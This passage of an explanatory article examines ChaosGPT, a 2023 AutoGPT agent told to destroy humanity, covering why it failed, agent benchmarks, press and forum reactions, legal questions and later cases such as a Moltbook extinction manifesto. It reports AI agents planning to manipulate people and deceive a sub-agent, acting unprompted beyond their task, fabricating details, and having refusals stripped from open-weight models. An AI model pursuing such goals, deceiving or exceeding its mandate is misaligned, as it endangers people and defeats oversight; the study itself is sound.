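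Nobody can do that for an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The person who holds the files can retrain the model or alter its internals, and can keep trying without anyone noticing. These changes don't always work. When Gupta and colleagues removed the refusal signal from their five models, refusals fell clearly in Command R and slightly in Mistral and Llama, but rose in Qwen and Gemma. Still, the holder loses only time when an attempt fails. Once one succeeds, the model is limited only by its competence and by the tools and accounts its operator can give it.

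## Why did ChaosGPT fail?

ChaosGPT's model accepted its goal and nobody had to approve its steps, yet the agent ended up with little more than what Futurism called "a combative Twitter account". The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that the agent lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. That is right, but it combines at least six problems. The agent had no tools that could achieve its goal. It planned badly, made errors that added up over a long run, and lost track of its own work. It also cost money at every step and relied on accounts that two companies could close.

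Most of these problems would have hindered an agent with a harmless goal just as much. AutoGPT couldn't reliably buy the right hair towel, so ChaosGPT's failure is weak evidence that destroying humanity is hard.

### No route from the tools to the goal

Most of what ChaosGPT could do had no effect on anyone. Searching and reading changed nothing, and the files it saved stayed on the operator's computer. Its tweets could matter only if a reader acted on them, and at first it had hardly any readers. The weapon it chose was also unavailable, because it had been detonated in 1961.

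The command to run code was the exception in principle, but the model would have had to write a working program, and the agent would have needed useful accounts. The coverage doesn't mention any program that ChaosGPT wrote.

ChaosGPT's limited tools and modest programming skill would have been enough by themselves to make it fail. With the same tools and skill, an agent that never made a mistake would have found better articles and written better tweets, but it would still have failed.

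### Planning by web search

A person planning for a distant goal often works backwards from it to a step they can take today. ChaosGPT mostly started with the commands it had. One of these was a web search, so it turned the goal of destruction into a search for "most destructive weapons", as Vice reported, and then tweeted about the article it found.

The model did work backwards once. The Decoder traced its reasoning from getting a bomb, to the power it would need for that, to manipulating people on Twitter to gain that power. Though the chain sounds sensible, the reported reasoning contains no estimate of how much power the agent needed, over whom, or how many followers would supply it, so no result could have counted as a failure.

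AutoGPT's developers tried to build in a check by telling the model to criticise itself constantly and reflect on its past decisions. But the model wrote its criticism in the same reply as its plan, with no new information in between. The flower-story run in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* shows how weak such checks could be. To choose the best of eight story ideas, the model used a sub-agent, which gave them ratings from 2 to 5, and then wrote a program to pick the highest. The program only compared opinions that another model had made up. The developer thought the model was basically guessing and could have done so without the program.

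A flower story can still work despite this, because a reader eventually judges it. Many errands have a built-in check, such as whether a booking goes through. None of ChaosGPT's steps could show that humanity was closer to destruction. The closest it came to a test was its later plan to analyse the comments under its tweets, which would have measured only attention.

### Fifty steps at 95%

Even a sound plan fails if its steps fail. If a plan has 50 steps that must all work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the whole plan has about an 8% chance of working (0.95^50). At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%. A 50% chance of success requires about 98.6% per step.

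| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is about eight times as likely to complete a 50-step task as one that does so 95% of the time, though the difference is hard to notice in a single step.

Real steps aren't independent, though, so this estimate can be too low or too high. It can be too low because agents can repair mistakes. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those errors has an effective reliability of 99% per step, which raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to 61%. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents much like AutoGPT for METR, an organisation that measures what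 AI systems can do on their own. They saw the agents recover from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained what had gone wrong. An agent usually gets such a message when its code fails, but not when its tweets fail to persuade anyone.

Errors also cluster in particular tasks. If an agent's steps work 99.9% of the time in half of its tasks and 90.1% of the time in the other half, the average is still 95%. But the agent finishes about 48% of its 50-step tasks, nearly all of them in the easier half, instead of the 8% it would finish if every step worked 95% of the time. Average reliability can therefore make an agent look incapable of tasks it usually completes.

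Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much retries help. If a step works half the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. But an agent that makes the same failing attempt ten times gains nothing from the last nine.

The arithmetic of accumulated errors fits ChaosGPT badly for a more basic reason. It gives the chance of finishing a plan and assumes that finishing the plan achieves the goal. ChaosGPT finished many of its steps, since its searches returned results and its tweets appeared. With perfect reliability, it would just have run more searches and posted more tweets. Accumulated errors therefore explain rather little about this run, though they explain a lot about AutoGPT in general.

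### Loops and lost work

AutoGPT's prompts included the model's older steps only as a summary, if at all. The developer on OpenAI's forum also noticed that each reply seemed to enter the next prompt twice, once from the stored notes and once from the conversation history, which wasted limited space.

An agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt can easily repeat it. In April 2023, thezvi described AutoGPT as prone to getting distracted or confused, getting caught in loops, and leaving things half-finished. He expected loops to be easy to fix, but Kinniment and colleagues found them persistent in their own four agents. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop, and at least two of the others also got into loops. Three of the four had room for far more text than AutoGPT's 4,000 words, so a short memory can't be the whole explanation. The researchers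 suspected that loops might depend on details such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They had set it to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely word each time and makes repetition more likely.

Agents can also drift to a different task. Dan Neidle (2023), a British tax lawyer, asked AutoGPT to find advisers marketing tax avoidance schemes. By his account, it found them and then tried, unprompted, to report them to the UK's tax authority over Twitter. It spent about half an hour trying to work out how to use Twitter's API, but failed.

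ChaosGPT's videos show less of this repetition, although an operator editing the footage would probably cut long runs of identical searches. They do show the agent going back to Google after the sub-agent refused, and returning in the second video to the manipulation it had started with.

### What fifty steps cost

OpenAI charged by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In spring 2023, according to Analytics India Magazine, the standard GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply, and could handle 8,000 tokens at a time.

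A step with a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply costs 15 cents, 12 for the prompt and 3 for the reply, so 50 steps cost $7.50. If every step nearly fills the window, with a 7,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, a step costs 27 cents and 50 steps cost $13.50. These estimates are consistent with the experience of a user on Hacker News, quoted by the magazine, who complained that AutoGPT had "just wasted $10 of API access". Most of the money goes on the prompt because the scaffold resends the instructions, notes and recent history at every step.

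Those sums are small for a hobbyist, but they add up because ChaosGPT's goals had no end point. At one step a minute and 15 cents a step, a continuous run costs $216 a day. The standard prompt included the line "every command has a cost", but the model had no budget to track and no income. If ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, as The Decoder reports, it cost much less.

Cost limited how long ChaosGPT could run, but it doesn't explain why the agent achieved nothing while it was running, because ten times the budget would only have paid for ten times as many searches.

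### Borrowed accounts

ChaosGPT reached its model through OpenAI's API, so it needed a working key for every call to the model. If OpenAI had cancelled the key, the scaffold and saved notes would have remained on the operator's computer with no model to use them. The agent also depended on Twitter to post publicly, and Twitter did eventually suspend its account.

AI agents in 2023 mostly couldn't open a new account to replace one they had lost. Kinniment and colleagues report that their agents often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers, so the testers supplied the accounts for most tasks. One agent, trying to sign up for web hosting, gave up on the first provider at a security check and then got stuck clicking the wrong element on the second provider's site. If ChaosGPT had lost its access, its operator would have had to restore it.

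Agents could also lose access for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Neidle's agent failed on Twitter largely because the company had closed its API to outsiders, a change too recent to appear in the model's training data, which ended in September 2021.

The suspension explains very little about the failure. By then the tweets had gone out and the press had written about them, but no reader had acted on any of them. The API key must have worked throughout both videos, because the model kept replying. ChaosGPT's dependence on two companies limited what it could do, but it never got far enough to reach that limit.

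### The same program on harmless tasks

AutoGPT's early reputation for failure rests mostly on anecdotes. thezvi found a few reports that it was useful for market research, which GPT-4 or Bing could largely do anyway. Two weeks after AutoGPT's release, Xiao (2023) called it unsuitable for real-world applications in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, an opinion piece on an AI company's blog. One member of OpenAI's forum wrote in *ChaosGPT* that no "looped GPT" tool could produce work of any quality without constant supervision. This is plausible because a person chatting with a model keeps correcting it, and continuous mode removes those corrections. Three sets of tests from 2023 measured the problem.

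*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) reports the most favourable results. It tested AutoGPT in two simulated environments and compared it with programs that earlier researchers had trained specifically for each one. WebShop is a copy of an online shop with about 1.2 million products scraped from Amazon. The agent has to buy an item that matches a description, such as a pink two-pack of hair towels for under $20, and must get the product, attributes, options and price all right. ALFWorld is a collection of text-based household games with tasks like heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

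| Agent | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Specially trained program | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Running on GPT-4, AutoGPT could complete some tasks. It beat the trained program in the shop by less than one task in 50, but in the household games it won 65 times to the trained program's 41. Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had practical potential. However, they had given it more help than ChaosGPT's operator did. They turned every possible action into a tool and added one to three worked examples, without which it performed poorly. AutoGPT's standard prompt listed its commands without examples.

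The choice of model mattered a lot. With GPT-3.5, which ChaosGPT probably used, the agent bought something in 86% of the shopping tasks but the right thing in only 12%. ChaosGPT's planning had much the same weakness, which could be measured in the shopping tasks. The agent carried on to the last step without making sure the earlier ones had worked. GPT-3.5 was also easy to lead into loops. When the researchers fed it suggestions from the trained program, which tended to repeat itself in the household games, its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. GPT-4 mostly ignored the bad suggestions and improved slightly.

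AutoGPT did much worse on open-ended research. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. Level 1 questions usually take at most five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions any number of both. One GAIA author worked on AutoGPT, so the benchmark was not designed to make AutoGPT look bad.

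| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

AutoGPT correctly answered 21 of 146 questions at Level 1, one of 245 at Level 2, and none of 75 at Level 3, or about 5% overall. At Level 2 it did worse than GPT-4, the model it ran on, did without any tools. It was also slow, averaging 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question, compared with 6.8 minutes for a person and about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone.

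AutoGPT's success rate fell more from Level 1 to Level 2 than the extra steps alone would explain. If five steps succeed 14.4% of the time, ten equally difficult steps should succeed about 2% of the time, but AutoGPT managed 0.4%. The steps at Level 2 were probably harder, since they involve combining tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the poor result came from the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4, and thought it needed a fresh evaluation.

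Later results support their suspicion that the scaffold was partly to blame. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) compares several GPT-4 scaffolds on GAIA's private test questions. AutoGPT scored 15.1%, 0.6% and 0% on the three levels, while a newer scaffold called FRIDAY scored 40.9%, 20.1% and 6.1%. The GPT-4 versions may not have been identical, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *AutoGen* (2023), the developers of a rival scaffold also found it difficult to make AutoGPT follow the rules of a set of browser exercises, although they had an interest in the comparison.

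The METR test by Kinniment and colleagues comes closest to ChaosGPT's ambitions. The researchers wanted to know how close AI agents were to surviving and spreading without human help, which would mean earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves. They built four agents with a loop similar to AutoGPT's, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to adapting a language model to handle longer texts. Human overseers intercepted risky actions. They also overrode the models' refusals, because the test measured ability, not willingness.

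Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on the four easiest tasks. No agent managed to set up a usable Bitcoin wallet or count the dogs in a picture. Agents invented names and email addresses, blamed working credentials for errors in their own code, and didn't give their sub-agents the information they needed.

Two of the tasks relate directly to ChaosGPT's goals. One, which resembles a small part of "attain immortality", required the agent to make sure its own program would restart after a crash. All four agents failed, and one tested its solution with a command that would have shut it down permanently if its real program had been running on that machine. The other task was deliberately harmful, a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The agent that got furthest researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing fake login page, and got stuck in a loop.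 The agents made the same kinds of mistakes on harmless tasks.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much evidence ChaosGPT's failure provides about the difficulty of destroying humanity. If the goal were no harder than an average GAIA question, AutoGPT would still have failed about 95% of the time, even with GPT-4. If the goal were impossible, it would have failed 100% of the time. The failure is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the goal is impossible as it is if the goal is that easy, so it should hardly change anyone's view of the difficulty. Destroying humanity is probably very hard, but the reasons for thinking so have nothing to do with this run.

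### Accidents of 2023 and obstacles in the goal

The loops, lost notes, frequent errors and high price were specific to the models and scaffolds of spring 2023, and they also spoiled harmless tasks such as shopping and writing stories about flowers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agent correctly answered 64.8% of 165 public GAIA questions, at about $4 a question. Kinniment and colleagues had warned in 2023 that they couldn't rule out much more capable agents in the near future based on their results.

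ChaosGPT's dependence on OpenAI was also partly an accident of timing, because nobody could then download a free model as good as GPT-4. Its dependence on Twitter was less accidental, because any platform has a reason to suspend an account that announces a plan to kill everybody, but not one run by an agent that writes stories about flowers.

ChaosGPT's poor planning came partly from its model and partly from its goal. A stronger model would have written a less childish plan, but the goal itself offers no sign of progress. No agent or person can practise destroying humanity the way an agent can practise shopping 50 times and learn from each mistake. Any measure of progress an agent chose, such as followers or money, would be a guess about what the goal requires.

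The lack of means also results mostly from the goal. AutoGPT's short command list was incidental, and a later operator could supply a longer one. But the things that could do damage on the scale the goal requires belong to other people, who guard them.

Those people would also resist, which makes failures harder to recover from. An agent that fails to buy a towel can usually try again the next day, because the shop wants its customers to succeed. If someone discovers a destructive plan, they can end all of its remaining steps at once. ChaosGPT made discovery certain by announcing its intentions on a public account, as its operator's stunt required. A secretive agent would avoid that mistake, but it would still need every step to go unnoticed, or at least unstopped.

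## How did the public, the platforms and the developers react?

The first reporters to cover ChaosGPT mostly mocked it. Know Your Meme dates the earliest articles, by Vice and the gaming site Dexerto, to 7 April 2023. Vice remarked that humanity was still here and closed with a screenshot of the "sum total of its efforts". Futurism ended with "Better luck next time, kid", though it called the experiment worrying, mostly because of the motives of the person behind it.

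### Alarmed and amused coverage

Most of the alarmed articles came in the following week. Fox News called the bot's commitment to its objective "more than a little unsettling". On 12 April the Indian site Firstpost published *Meet ChatGPT's evil cousin ChaosGPT, who wants to bomb humans into oblivion* (Das, 2023). Around the same time Republic World wrote of "nefarious plans" and a "terrifying series of events". Dataconomy (2023) asked whether the bot could destroy humanity and answered, "Hopefully not, but we have to wait to make sure."

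IFLScience falls between the two groups. It opened its article by regretting to inform readers that an AI was trying to destroy humanity as they read, then called the AI's attempts "pretty laughable".

All these writers had the same video and tweets to work from, and the alarmed ones could also have read Vice. They differed in which facts they passed on:

| Outlet | Said that the sub-agent didn't help | Gave a follower count | Said that little had happened |
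|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Yes | 19 | Yes |
| Futurism | Yes | No | Yes |
| IFLScience | Yes, in a clause | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Fox News | No | No | Yes, near the end |
| Republic World | No | No | No |

Leaving out the sub-agent's refusal changed the story most. Fox News wrote that ChaosGPT had "tapped other A.I. bots for assistance", but the agent had asked only one sub-agent, which refused. Fox News also attributed the warning "Use at your own risk" to the bot, though AutoGPT's maintainers had written it for everyone who switched on continuous mode. Republic World embedded the tweet about eliminating human beings and later quoted its second half as an example of the bot's continuing threats, which made one tweet look like two.

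Both outlets wrongly credited AutoGPT to OpenAI, which made a hobbyist's experiment look like a version of a leading company's product. Both articles ended by mentioning the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others called for a six-month halt to AI training. The letter came out before ChaosGPT, and a halt to training would not have affected an agent that ran on an existing model.

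The amused articles also exaggerated, for example in their talk of sourcing nukes, but readers of Vice or Futurism would at least have learned how the attempt turned out.

The early coverage also helped the account gain followers, which later articles could then report. When the account had about 2,600 followers, Vice's second article, *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*, reported that its tweets were getting fewer than a hundred likes each. Two days later, on 14 April, a member of the Scanalyst forum counted 9,778 followers, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a thread titled *ChaosGPT*. The account gained another 104 while the member was writing the post.

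IFLScience raised a narrower worry about those followers. It wrote that most people would not help a Twitter bot, but that someone like the Google engineer who had hired a lawyer for his company's chatbot might be persuaded by ChaosGPT or a stronger successor. The concern is reasonable in general, but no such person came forward in ChaosGPT's case.

### Other users

Vice reported that some in the AutoGPT community were horrified, and that someone had posted the video on the project's Discord chat server with the comment "This is not funny". The Vice writer disagreed, "for now, at least", since the agent could do little more than search Google and tweet. The two views may not conflict, because the writer was judging the result and the Discord user may well have been judging the attempt.

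A member of OpenAI's forum started a thread titled *ChaosGPT*, listing the five goals and asking what others thought. One person replied that the project sounded a bit like clickbait. Another found it "seriously entertaining and disturbing at the same time" and compared the agent to Professor Chaos, a child's supervillain alter ego in the cartoon *South Park*.

A newcomer to the forum wanted ChaosGPT shut down immediately, arguing that even the slightest chance of success was too much because an agent that could run its own code might hack into a country's nuclear weapons. The newcomer also suspected that the agent's interest in the Tsar Bomba was a deliberate blunder to make people think it was harmless. No evidence could count against that suspicion, since clever and foolish behaviour would both be signs of danger. It also fits badly with the fact that the agent had printed on the screen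 its plan to deceive a sub-agent.

A member replied that OpenAI had already tested GPT-4's hacking and found it less efficient than a human professional. The newcomer asked what would happen with GPT-5, or with better methods for getting GPT-4 to check its own work, and said that ChaosGPT had been a reason to come round to the proposed six-month pause. This was the newcomer's better argument, because the test results for GPT-4 might not hold for later models. A third member worried about another flaw like the one found in 2021 in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software. An agent that read the web might find instructions for exploiting it.

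### The argument on LessWrong

Readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, took the stunt more seriously and disagreed more sharply about it. Much of their argument took place in the comments on an April 2023 post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. The post called ChaosGPT "too stupid to get very far" but predicted that it would get smarter as models and scaffolds improved. The writer had felt a first "visceral fear" of AI destroying humanity while reading the thoughts of something that was working out how to kill people.

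One commenter argued that people were learning to laugh when someone told an AI to hurt them and it failed, and that this would backfire once the underlying model could do serious damage. The commenter wanted outrage instead, and wanted the operator prosecuted, perhaps for attempted terrorism. Someone replied that this was "a bit much". Another commenter predicted that legislators would act only after something bad had happened, because until then late-night comedians would mock any politician who raised the issue.

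One contributor had mixed feelings about the stunt, thinking it would probably do "immense good" for public awareness but that nobody could rule out a dumb bot coming up with a clever idea by accident. Another thought an agent told to make cookies would be equally dangerous, because the danger comes from how relentlessly an agent pursues whatever goal it has.

The attempt came within a week of the tool's release, and one reader was shaken by how easily it had happened. This person had been imagining elaborate disasters, in which an AI pretends to cooperate until it is sure of winning, and now realised that "some idiot" would simply give a later model the goal of destroying the world. Someone objected in reply that researchers already understood this danger, though seeing people actually do it might be new to some.

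Another commenter came away less worried. They had expected the agent to make no progress toward its objective, and it did even worse. They took the failure as evidence that connecting copies of a GPT model would not produce a generally capable AI, though a GPT-5 or a cleverer arrangement might. Someone else warned against concluding so much from AutoGPT, whose design looked flawed, and still more from ChaosGPT, whose operator seemed to want entertainment more than a working product. The less worried commenter replied that if GPT-4 had the raw ability, even a crude scaffold should have brought it out.

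Later tests supported the warning, since a newer GPT-4 scaffold did far better than AutoGPT on the GAIA questions. But in a comment apparently from around the end of 2024, the original poster conceded that progress had been slower than expected. Models had been worse at step-by-step reasoning than the poster had assumed, and agents had struggled to read web pages without being able to see them. The poster still expected agents to become dangerous.

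The Center for AI Safety used the episode in its newsletter to illustrate the risk from individual bad actors, but made clear that this attempt had produced only a tweet.

### Twitter and OpenAI

Twitter suspended the account on 20 April 2023, 15 days after its first tweets. No reason is on public record. The call to eliminate human beings is an obvious possible reason, but Twitter had left it up for two weeks while news outlets quoted it. The account had also been sending appeals to internet personalities since 9 April, which may have looked like spam.

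Twitter explained very little that month. On Friday 21 April Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, used a Twitter account to announce a medical chatbot, and Twitter suspended the account over the weekend. When Gizmodo (2023) asked about it, the company replied with a poop emoji. Twitter suspended two AI-related accounts within a few days, but it had banned Shkreli years earlier over his treatment of a journalist, so it may have suspended his new account for that reason alone and not as part of a clampdown.

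One member of OpenAI's forum was "surprised but not-surprised" by the ChaosGPT ban, and thought an account so open about its reasoning shouldn't have been banned. But if the objection is to the content of the tweets, that openness does little to answer it.

No statement by OpenAI about ChaosGPT has come to light, nor has any report that the company cancelled the operator's API key. It may have done so privately, and outsiders could not have told whether the key had been cancelled or the operator had lost interest.

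OpenAI did act publicly in a later case. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* describes an engineer, known online as STS 3D, who built a rifle mount that took spoken commands through OpenAI's API and could aim and fire automatically. OpenAI cut off his access after a video of the mount went viral. In a statement that BroBible reprinted, the company claimed to have identified the violation before the press asked about it, and cited its ban on using its services to develop weapons or to automate "certain systems that can affect personal safety".

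The difference may simply be that the rifle could have hurt somebody, while ChaosGPT had produced text about a bomb. In a later edition of its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". That wording would probably cover an operator who announces a plan to kill everyone, whether or not the plan could work, but OpenAI would still decide whether a stunt was worth acting on.

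### AutoGPT's maintainers and other developers

AutoGPT's maintainers had already published a warning about continuous mode, which ChaosGPT's operator ignored. They don't seem to have changed the program in response to ChaosGPT. Two copies of the project made by other programmers, both called *Auto-GPT*, preserve READMEs from after the project's first days. One still has a section on continuous mode, followed by sections on the program's limitations and a disclaimer. The other shows that the program still waited for the user's approval by default.

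So the program's main protection was still the requirement that a person approve its actions. That helps when an agent misunderstands its user, but an operator who wants the destruction, or wants to film it, can turn the requirement off. There is no evidence that the maintainers removed the tweet command in June because of ChaosGPT.

The developers could have blocked certain goals in the code, but anyone could have deleted the block because the code was open and ran on the operator's own computer. Only the company supplying the model could enforce a rule.

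The developers of similar programs were mainly worried about other things. When Fortune (2023) asked about the risks, BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, talked about the cost of running these programs and said he warned users about it clearly. The same article quotes Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, who considered language models "quite limited" by themselves but thought agents built on them could be much more powerful.

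Developers who hosted an agent service had more control over its use than those who released a free download. AgentGPT, for example, let visitors start an agent from a web page, so its developers could have checked each goal before the agent began. No public evidence shows whether they blocked goals like ChaosGPT's in 2023.

### Could the operator be prosecuted?

One contributor to the LessWrong thread was almost certain that such a stunt was already a crime "to the extent it's actually dangerous". They compared it to rolling a boulder down a hill, which can make a person liable for recklessly endangering others even if the boulder hits nobody. But endangerment offences require a real risk to someone, and a few searches and tweets created none.

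A charge of attempt looks more promising at first, because it doesn't require that anyone came close to being harmed. In England and most American states, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the crime was impossible in the circumstances. For example, a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft. So the fact that ChaosGPT had no realistic chance of succeeding would not automatically be a defence.

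The prosecution would still have to prove that the operator intended the crime, and recklessness is generally not enough. Giving a program a cartoon villain's goals and posting a video of the result is good evidence that the operator wanted an audience, which makes criminal intent harder to prove. The operator must also have gone beyond preparation. Looking up the name of a bomb would not meet the test in English law, which requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", or in the many American states that require a "substantial step" towards the crime.

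The less a method could achieve, the harder it is to persuade a jury that the person using it meant to succeed. Some legal systems also make direct allowance for hopeless attempts. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, lets a court reduce the offence, or in extreme cases dismiss the prosecution, when the conduct was so unlikely to lead to a crime that neither the conduct nor the person endangers the public. German courts can waive punishment when someone fails to see, out of gross ignorance, that an attempt could never work. A common example is a person who fires an air pistol at a high-flying plane to bring it down.

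Other offences fit no better. Soliciting or conspiring to commit a crime generally requires another person, and a language model isn't one. The tweets might count as threats, but courts look at how a reader would take them. In 2012 the High Court in London overturned the conviction of Paul Chambers, who had joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport, because people who saw the message would not have found it menacing. A tweet about getting hold of the Tsar Bomba, from an account called ChaosGPT, is if anything easier to recognise as a joke.

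Prosecutors would have a much simpler case if an agent did something unlawful, such as breaking into a computer or defrauding someone. They could then charge the operator with that act and mention the agent's larger goal only as evidence of motive. ChaosGPT committed no such act. Prosecutors would also have had to identify the operator and determine which country's law applied, and neither is publicly known. As of late 2026, there is no public record of a criminal charge against ChaosGPT's operator or anyone else over a stunt of this kind.

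## What similar attempts have been made since?

Few people have repeated ChaosGPT in public. BabyAGI's creator had done a similar run slightly earlier, and two more possible cases followed in early 2026, a manifesto for human extinction and a series of attacks on software projects. A third agent from the same weeks is included for contrast because it publicly attacked a real person without having a destructive goal. This section compares the cases by the goal the operator set, the model and tools the agent had, what outsiders confirmed, what a person did instead of the agent, and how each case ended.

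### Nakajima's paperclips

Shortly before ChaosGPT appeared, Yohei Nakajima gave the forerunner of BabyAGI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It first produced a set of security measures.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip example in 2003. He imagined an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. It isn't hostile to people, but it has a reason to stop them from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. People's bodies, farmland and cities also contain material it could turn into paperclips. The AI would therefore end up trying to destroy humanity, which was one of ChaosGPT's goals from the start. The argument requires a goal that can never be completed and an AI that can get its way when people resist. Nakajima's run had such a goal, but its AI was nowhere near capable enough to overcome human resistance.

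One answer can't show why the model put security measures first. They look ominous because an AI that protects itself from interference before making any paperclips is doing what Bostrom described. A more ordinary explanation is that business plans often have a section on security, and language models are trained on many business plans. They are also trained on a lot of writing about paperclips and AI, and a model that picked up the reference might well put safety or security first.

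The program couldn't have carried out its measures, because the original version only wrote text. According to Kahn, Nakajima built it to automate a whole company, not to test dangerous goals, after he noticed people asking ChatGPT to be their startup co-founder, a trend called HustleGPT. A friend who saw his tweet about the prototype named it BabyAGI, and Nakajima decided only after that that it would work better as a general assistant for tasks.

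The account of the paperclip run comes from Nakajima himself, though there is little in it to doubt. Other users repeated the test with BabyAGI and AutoGPT so often that people joked that everyone's first AutoGPT run was about paperclips. No report describes any of these runs making a paperclip or harming anyone.

### A manifesto on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit whose accounts are meant to belong to AI agents. It opened in the last week of January 2026. Futurism reports that its creator, Matt Schlicht, told the New York Times he wanted to give his own agent a purpose beyond to-do lists and email. Most of the agents run on a scaffold called OpenClaw. An agent's operator describes its character in a text file, and a timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

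By 31 January, people on X (formerly Twitter) were sharing screenshots of "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", a post by an account named Evil that called for human extinction. The tech investor Bryan Johnson was among those who shared them. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes the post's claim that humans "are made of rot and greed" and lists its four articles, which run from "The Human Plague" to "The World of Steel". The post received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and another agent mocked it as edgy.

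The manifesto closely resembles ChaosGPT's tweets, and both accounts have villainous names. But ChaosGPT's operator published the agent's goals and footage of its steps, and nobody has published anything comparable for Evil. An operator may have given the agent the goal of human extinction, given it a nasty personality and let the model generate the rest, or written the whole manifesto by hand. The model behind the account is also unknown.

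Outsiders can confirm only that the post appeared and collected votes, and the votes don't mean much. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A few people with many agents could have made almost any post look popular.

An agent may not have written Evil's post. Gal Nagli of Wiz found that he could obtain credentials to pose as any agent on the site, and that he could edit existing posts. He told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. No report describes Evil doing anything beyond posting.

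### How much of Moltbook was people?

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to distinguish agents from people. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at fairly steady intervals, while one whose operator keeps telling it to post should be more erratic. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

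Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts. The average is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.2. Another account leaves gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours. It has the same average, but its coefficient is well over 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second.

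Li also looked at where the site's most famous themes came from. The earliest post that matched the search for anti-human content appeared on 30 January, from an account whose coefficient of 0.88 puts it in the unclear middle group. That account was not necessarily Evil, since the search was for a theme and not for the manifesto. Anti-human posts made up 0.43% of all posts before a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours, and 0.06% afterwards. Every operator had to log their agents in again after the breach, so Li took this sevenfold fall as a sign that people had been keeping the theme going.

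The fall is weaker evidence than it looks. A fashion can pass in a few days, and someone who had made the joke once had no need to repeat it. All six themes Li tracked declined after the restart, including the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested to the agents. Li attributed that phrase's decline to a disruption in the suggestions, so a decline isn't always a sign of human prompting.

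The timing measure has problems too. Li found no relationship between it and either the content of the posts or the characteristics of the accounts' owners. The main support for it is the restart, but Li describes that in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage the irregular, human-run accounts came back first, and in another the regular ones resumed before their operators got involved.

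By contrast, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that only 15–20% of active posters had some human steering, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. That is probably too low, since an operator who secretly types an agent's posts is unlikely to say so in the profile. The study also left out spam, which made up 58% of the posts it collected. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives no estimate because Moltbook doesn't check whether an account is an agent, a person or something in between.

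The share of steered accounts may matter less in Evil's case than it seems. Posting times can show whether a person was prompting an agent that day, but even an agent that posts on a perfect schedule follows a character that somebody wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) makes this point about the site in general. The people who run agents there set out the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules in text files, and some give their agents much more latitude than others. ChaosGPT's persona worked in much the same way.

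An agent could also have written the manifesto without any such instruction. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that any version of Moltbook would probably contain a manifesto for destroying all humans, because the models learned from so much science fiction about robots taking over. This is less likely in Evil's case, because somebody who gives an agent that name has usually decided what kind of agent it will be.

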